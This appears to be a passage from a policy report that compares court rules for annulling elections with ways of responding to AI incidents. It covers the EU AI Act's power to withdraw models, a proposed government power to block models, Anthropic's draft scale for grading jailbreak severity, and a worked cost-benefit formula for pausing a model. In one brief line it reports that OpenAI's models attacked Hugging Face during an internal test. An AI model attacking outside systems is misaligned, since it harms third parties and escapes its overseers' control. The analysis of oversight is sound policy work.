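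The cases aren't independent either, since Malawi's judges and politicians had watched Kenya's rerun fail. In February 2020, Baulch and Resnick warned in *Africa's litigated democracy* (2020), citing Kenya's experience, that rerunning an election might not restore faith in a fragile democracy, and ISS Today's *Malawi's court gives electoral justice in Africa a much-needed boost* (2020) was similarly cautious. Less than five months later, Malawi's opposition took part in the rerun and won it.

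## Rules and calculations for choosing a response

Austria's judges annulled an election because a breach might have changed the result. Kenya's judges thought a serious enough breach justified annulment whether or not it affected the result. In January 2025, seven weeks after Romania annulled its election, the Venice Commission set out conditions that every such ruling should meet. There is no agreed list of conditions for responses to AI incidents. But European courts have a general test for drastic measures, the European Union has new powers over AI models, and Anthropic has drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks. The hardest part of choosing a response is weighing the harm it prevents against the harm it does, and a simple calculation can help.

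### When a court may annul an election

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) treats annulling an election as a last resort because voters "must trust that their vote is final". Its main condition for annulment is that irregularities may have affected the outcome. The commission considers it too strict to require proof that they did, but they must at least raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. The Green European Journal overstated this condition when it wrote that irregularities must be shown to have directly affected the outcome.

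Norway and Romania appear to require that a breach more likely than not influenced the result, which is a stricter test than Austria's. If so, the Romanian court may not have met its own country's standard, since it never tried to show how many votes the hidden campaign had won.

The Venice Commission also says that annulling an election must do less harm than accepting the flawed result. It offers no method for comparing the two harms, but it does recognise collateral distrust. It warns that annulling an election over minor misconduct could make people mistrust the courts and stay at home for the repeat vote.

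Most of the other conditions are about scope and procedure:

- The court should annul the vote only in the places affected, unless a partial rerun would itself be unfair.
- Candidates who stand to lose from the decision should be able to submit evidence and arguments, even if the court took up the case on its own initiative.
- The court should say exactly which violations it found and on what evidence, and it must not rely solely on classified intelligence.
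- People should be able to challenge a violation as soon as it happens, so that courts can settle complaints about candidates or campaigning before the vote.
- The authorities should make sure that the problem doesn't recur in the new election.

The procedural conditions would suit AI incidents well, since an authority can name the fault, hear the company and restrict only the affected function. The main condition is harder to transfer, because an authority can suspend an AI model for ten days, whereas a court examines an election after it is over and can't annul it temporarily. An authority can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court needs, as long as the suspension is short and somebody uses the time to investigate.

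### Proportionality, step by step

Courts in Europe and many other places use a test called proportionality to decide whether an authority has gone too far. It usually has four steps, and a measure has to pass all of them:

1. The authority has a legitimate aim, such as protecting health.
2. The measure is suitable, meaning that it can help to achieve the aim.
3. The measure is necessary, meaning that no milder one would achieve the aim equally well.
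4. The measure is balanced, meaning that the harm it does is not excessive compared with the benefit.

In the Fedesa case of 1990, the European Court of Justice applied this test to a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. The ban's opponents argued that it was unsuitable because it would create a black market, unnecessary because information and advice would have been enough to calm worried consumers, and unbalanced because traders' losses were excessive. The court rejected all three arguments. It said it would overturn such a measure only if it was manifestly inappropriate, so authorities have a lot of leeway where the law leaves them a political choice.

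The necessity step, the third in the test, is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose a tutoring app has given children dangerous advice, and a regulator has to choose between suspending the app and requiring a filter that would block 90% of such answers. The filter is milder but protects children less, so the suspension passes the necessity step and the decision depends on the fourth step. If the regulator had decided beforehand how much risk was acceptable, and the filter met that standard, the suspension would fail the necessity step. Deciding on an acceptable level of risk in advance therefore restrains drastic responses more than the test alone does.

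### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents from the company and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a risk. The Commission may then ask the company to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

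Under the Act, the Commission may "request" these measures, but a company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Oddly, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to request that a company reduce a risk, but not to make the more drastic request that it withdraw a model. A withdrawal request only has to be "necessary and appropriate", though the general principle of proportionality still applies.

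The Act contains several procedural safeguards:

- Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.
- The Commission has to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it.
- The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond beforehand. In an emergency the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.
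- The company can go to the EU's courts, which may cancel or change a fine.

The US letter about Claude Fable 5 gave no specifics, so it would not have met the second of these requirements. The emergency exception will probably matter most in practice, since ten working days is a long time to leave a dangerous jailbreak open.

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission therefore probably could not have stopped the kind of internal test in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

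### Amodei's proposed blocking power

In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a power that would fill that gap. Governments could block the release, training and internal use of frontier models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He wants these decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He still opposes a general pause in AI development, so the power is meant for individual models.

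He would also have a qualified agency block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. In *AI*, a commentary on the essay, Parekh (2026) points out that the two ideas together come close to a licence to train. An agency could prevent a company from building a model even if no harm was imminent. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposals the same day, but according to Parekh, the proposals specified no government role or means of enforcement.

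Lifland doubts that any process could remove contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. An agency could follow every rule and still have to guess how dangerous a model was. He supports the power anyway, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. He would rather slow AI development by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure than how dangerous a model is.

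David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Others object to companies having too much say. In September, Karpf had asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Amodei agrees at least that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. A government agency would address Karpf's concern better than another voluntary promise, as long as the companies don't write its rules.

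Governments can also misuse such a power. An administration that had quarrelled with a company could follow the prescribed process and still judge that company's models more harshly than its rivals'. Requiring published reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would make this harder. The proposal also has to become law, and Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation of AI.

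### Grading a jailbreak

None of these rules says how dangerous a particular jailbreak is. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for this, on which it had been working with the partner companies in its Glasswing programme. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | It helps experts, and not only novices |
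| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on many; one that works on a single vulnerability scores zero |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could find the method | The method is public or very easy to find |

The sum of the scores determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

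People can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, if nobody can fix the flaw soon, or if attackers can combine it with another flaw. The option to raise the level matters because adding up the scores can produce too low a level for a jailbreak that is extremely dangerous but narrow and hard to find.

Anthropic hopes the scale will help companies and governments discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. But its explanation of the levels doesn't specify a response for each, so two parties could agree that a jailbreak was "medium" and still disagree about shutting the model down. They could agree on the responses beforehand. For example, a low level might call for a routine fix, a high level for restricting the affected function immediately, and a critical level for taking the model offline unless the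 company could fix the vulnerability within hours.

The companies that wrote the draft also have an interest in it. Anthropic would grade jailbreaks of its own models, and the most important criterion resembles its defence in June, when it argued that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If that was right, Amazon's jailbreak would rank at or near the bottom of the scale.

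The criterion still makes sense, since a shutdown achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the help available elsewhere changes over time, and the scores change with it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before anyone else would have scored high, but one that found it today would score zero because every scanner now detects it. By the same logic, each powerful model a company releases lowers the scores of later jailbreaks, even as attackers' abilities grow. An independent body could apply the scale and keep a separate record of how much attackers can do in total.

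### A calculation

Suppose that a company discovers a fault and can either pause the model (the drastic response, d) or apply a targeted fix (the proportionate one, p). It expects to know much more in t days. Until then, the pause is better when

λ·t·h·(e_d − e_p) > (B_d − B_p)·t + (T_d − T_p)

Here λ is the number of harmful events a day if nobody responds, and h is the harm each one does. The left side is the extra harm that the pause prevents. The right side is the extra cost of the pause, made up of the benefits people lose each day (B) and the lasting cost of added distrust (T). All the figures in this example are invented:

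| | Pause (d) | Targeted fix (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm prevented, e | 1 | 0.9 |
| Benefit lost per day, B | $300,000 | $20,000 |
| Lasting cost of distrust, T | $2 million | $0.2 million |

With λ = 0.2 and t = 10, the company expects two harmful events. The pause prevents both, and the fix prevents 1.8 on average. The pause costs $280,000 a day more than the fix, or $2.8 million over ten days, plus $1.8 million more in distrust, for a total of $4.6 million. Dividing this by the difference of 0.2 events gives $23 million, the harm per event at which the two responses are equally good. If a typical event does more harm than that, the company should pause the model.

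The US Department of Transportation has in recent years valued a prevented death at roughly $13 million. At that value, an event that killed one person would not justify the pause in this example, but one that killed two would. Some people will find this calculation repellent, but an authority that chooses the fix has accepted some such trade-off even if it never writes the number down.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

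| Change to the example | Break-even harm per event |
|---|---|
| None | $23 million |
| The fix prevents 99% of the harm | $230 million |
| The fix prevents 50% of the harm | $4.6 million |
| Learning more takes 30 days | $17 million |
| The pause costs no more trust than the fix (T_d = $0.2 million) | $14 million |
| The pause reassures people (T_d = −$1 million) | $8 million |
| The pause reassures people a lot (T_d = −$2.6 million) | Zero |

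The quality of the fix makes the biggest difference, so a company that wants to avoid a pause should put its effort into testing the fix. A longer wait favours the pause here only because the formula counts distrust once, however long the pause lasts. But people would probably lose more trust in the third week than in the first.

T_d can be negative because a pause sometimes reassures people, as the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause reassured many who trusted the CDC. If the reassurance is worth $2.6 million or more, the formula supports a pause however small the harm is. That result is suspect because a company could then justify a pause as publicity. T should therefore exclude justified distrust and unwarranted reassurance.

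The formula also assumes that attackers cannot switch to another model. If switching would let them cause 60% of the harm anyway, the pause prevents only 40% of the harm and the fix prevents 36%. The break-even harm then rises from $23 million to $57.5 million. This adjustment accounts for capability gain, the first criterion on Anthropic's scale.

### Catastrophes and unknown probabilities

An average doesn't show how much of it comes from rare disasters. Suppose that most events in the example do $5 million of damage, but one in 10,000 does $1 trillion. The rare disasters add $100 million to the average, so the company should pause. If only one event in 100,000 does that much damage, they add $10 million, the average is about $15 million and the fix is better. The decision depends on which probability is right, and nobody can tell the two apart for a new model.

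If the possible harm has no limit, the formula recommends the drastic response whenever it prevents even slightly more of that harm, however unlikely the harm is. It would always recommend the same for every capable model, so it would be useless for choosing a response. The formula should also count irreversible harm from drastic responses, since restricting a vaccine, for example, can lead to deaths.

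It is better to set a fixed limit for the worst harms than to include them in the calculation. An authority could require a model to be taken offline whenever the chance that it will help somebody cause mass deaths exceeds a set level, regardless of the consequences of a shutdown. Somebody would still have to estimate that chance, but the company couldn't argue that its revenue outweighs it. The formula would then apply only to harms that society can recover from.

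For these, the main difficulty is estimating λ, because a jailbreak found yesterday has no record of harm. Days without harmful events still give some information. If harmful events occur at random at a rate of λ a day, the chance of seeing none in n days is e^(−λn), where e is about 2.718. This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3/n, so statisticians would treat 3/n as a cautious upper limit on λ after n quiet days. After three quiet days, the time Fable 5 had been out when the US order arrived, the limit is one event a day. After 30 quiet days, it is one event every ten days. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even harm is $4.6 million at one event a day and $46 million at one every ten days.

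An authority that uses these cautious limits will pause new models more readily than established ones, which seems right. The method fails if attacks go unnoticed, or if somebody publishes the jailbreak and the rate jumps. It is often easier to calculate the break-even harm for a range of plausible rates, then ask whether the real harm is likely to be above or below all of those values. If it lies between them, the calculation doesn't settle whether to pause, and a short pause with a fixed review date may be justified by the information alone.

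### Who supplies the figures

The company usually knows best what a pause would cost, and it has a strong incentive to exaggerate. If the company in the example claimed a pause would cost $900,000 a day instead of $300,000, the break-even harm would rise from $23 million to $53 million. An authority can guard against this by asking for estimates before any incident and checking them against usage records. It should also leave out revenue that simply moves to a competitor. Customers who switch to another model for ten days lose some time and quality, but society doesn't lose everything they would have paid.

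Companies will also tend to predict lasting distrust, and T is the hardest figure for outsiders to check. The surveys of German companies after the Fable 5 order and of Americans after the vaccine pause are reasons to doubt very large values of T. Governments can exaggerate too, especially if they keep their evidence secret and ask others to accept a high λ or h. Each side should have to publish its estimates, or at least show them to an independent evaluator.

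Engineers can estimate how well a fix works, but how to weigh a day without the service against a small risk to strangers is a political question. A company left to answer it alone will count its own lost sales in full and may ignore harm it is not liable for.

A company can also get a lenient response by withholding evidence that would justify a drastic one, as Cruise did at first. An authority that discovers the omission should lower its estimate of e_p, because it can no longer rely on what the company says about the fix. If e_p falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in the example, the break-even harm falls from $23 million to about $3.3 million. Kenya's judges reasoned similarly about the electoral commission's closed servers.

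Companies may still decide that hiding a fault is worth the risk. If a pause would cost a company $5 million and the chance of being found out is 20%, honesty is cheaper only if the penalty is above $25 million. Regulators and prosecutors obtained three payments from Cruise, totaling about $2.1 million. The suspension hurt the company far more, but using suspensions as punishment also harms passengers and customers. Large fines avoid this harm. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover also applies to companies that give the European Commission misleading information. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

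Fines don't solve the problem for outsiders who find a fault. After Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak, a product that many people used disappeared. Another company that depends on a model may hesitate to report a flaw in it if doing so would probably mean losing access to the model overnight.
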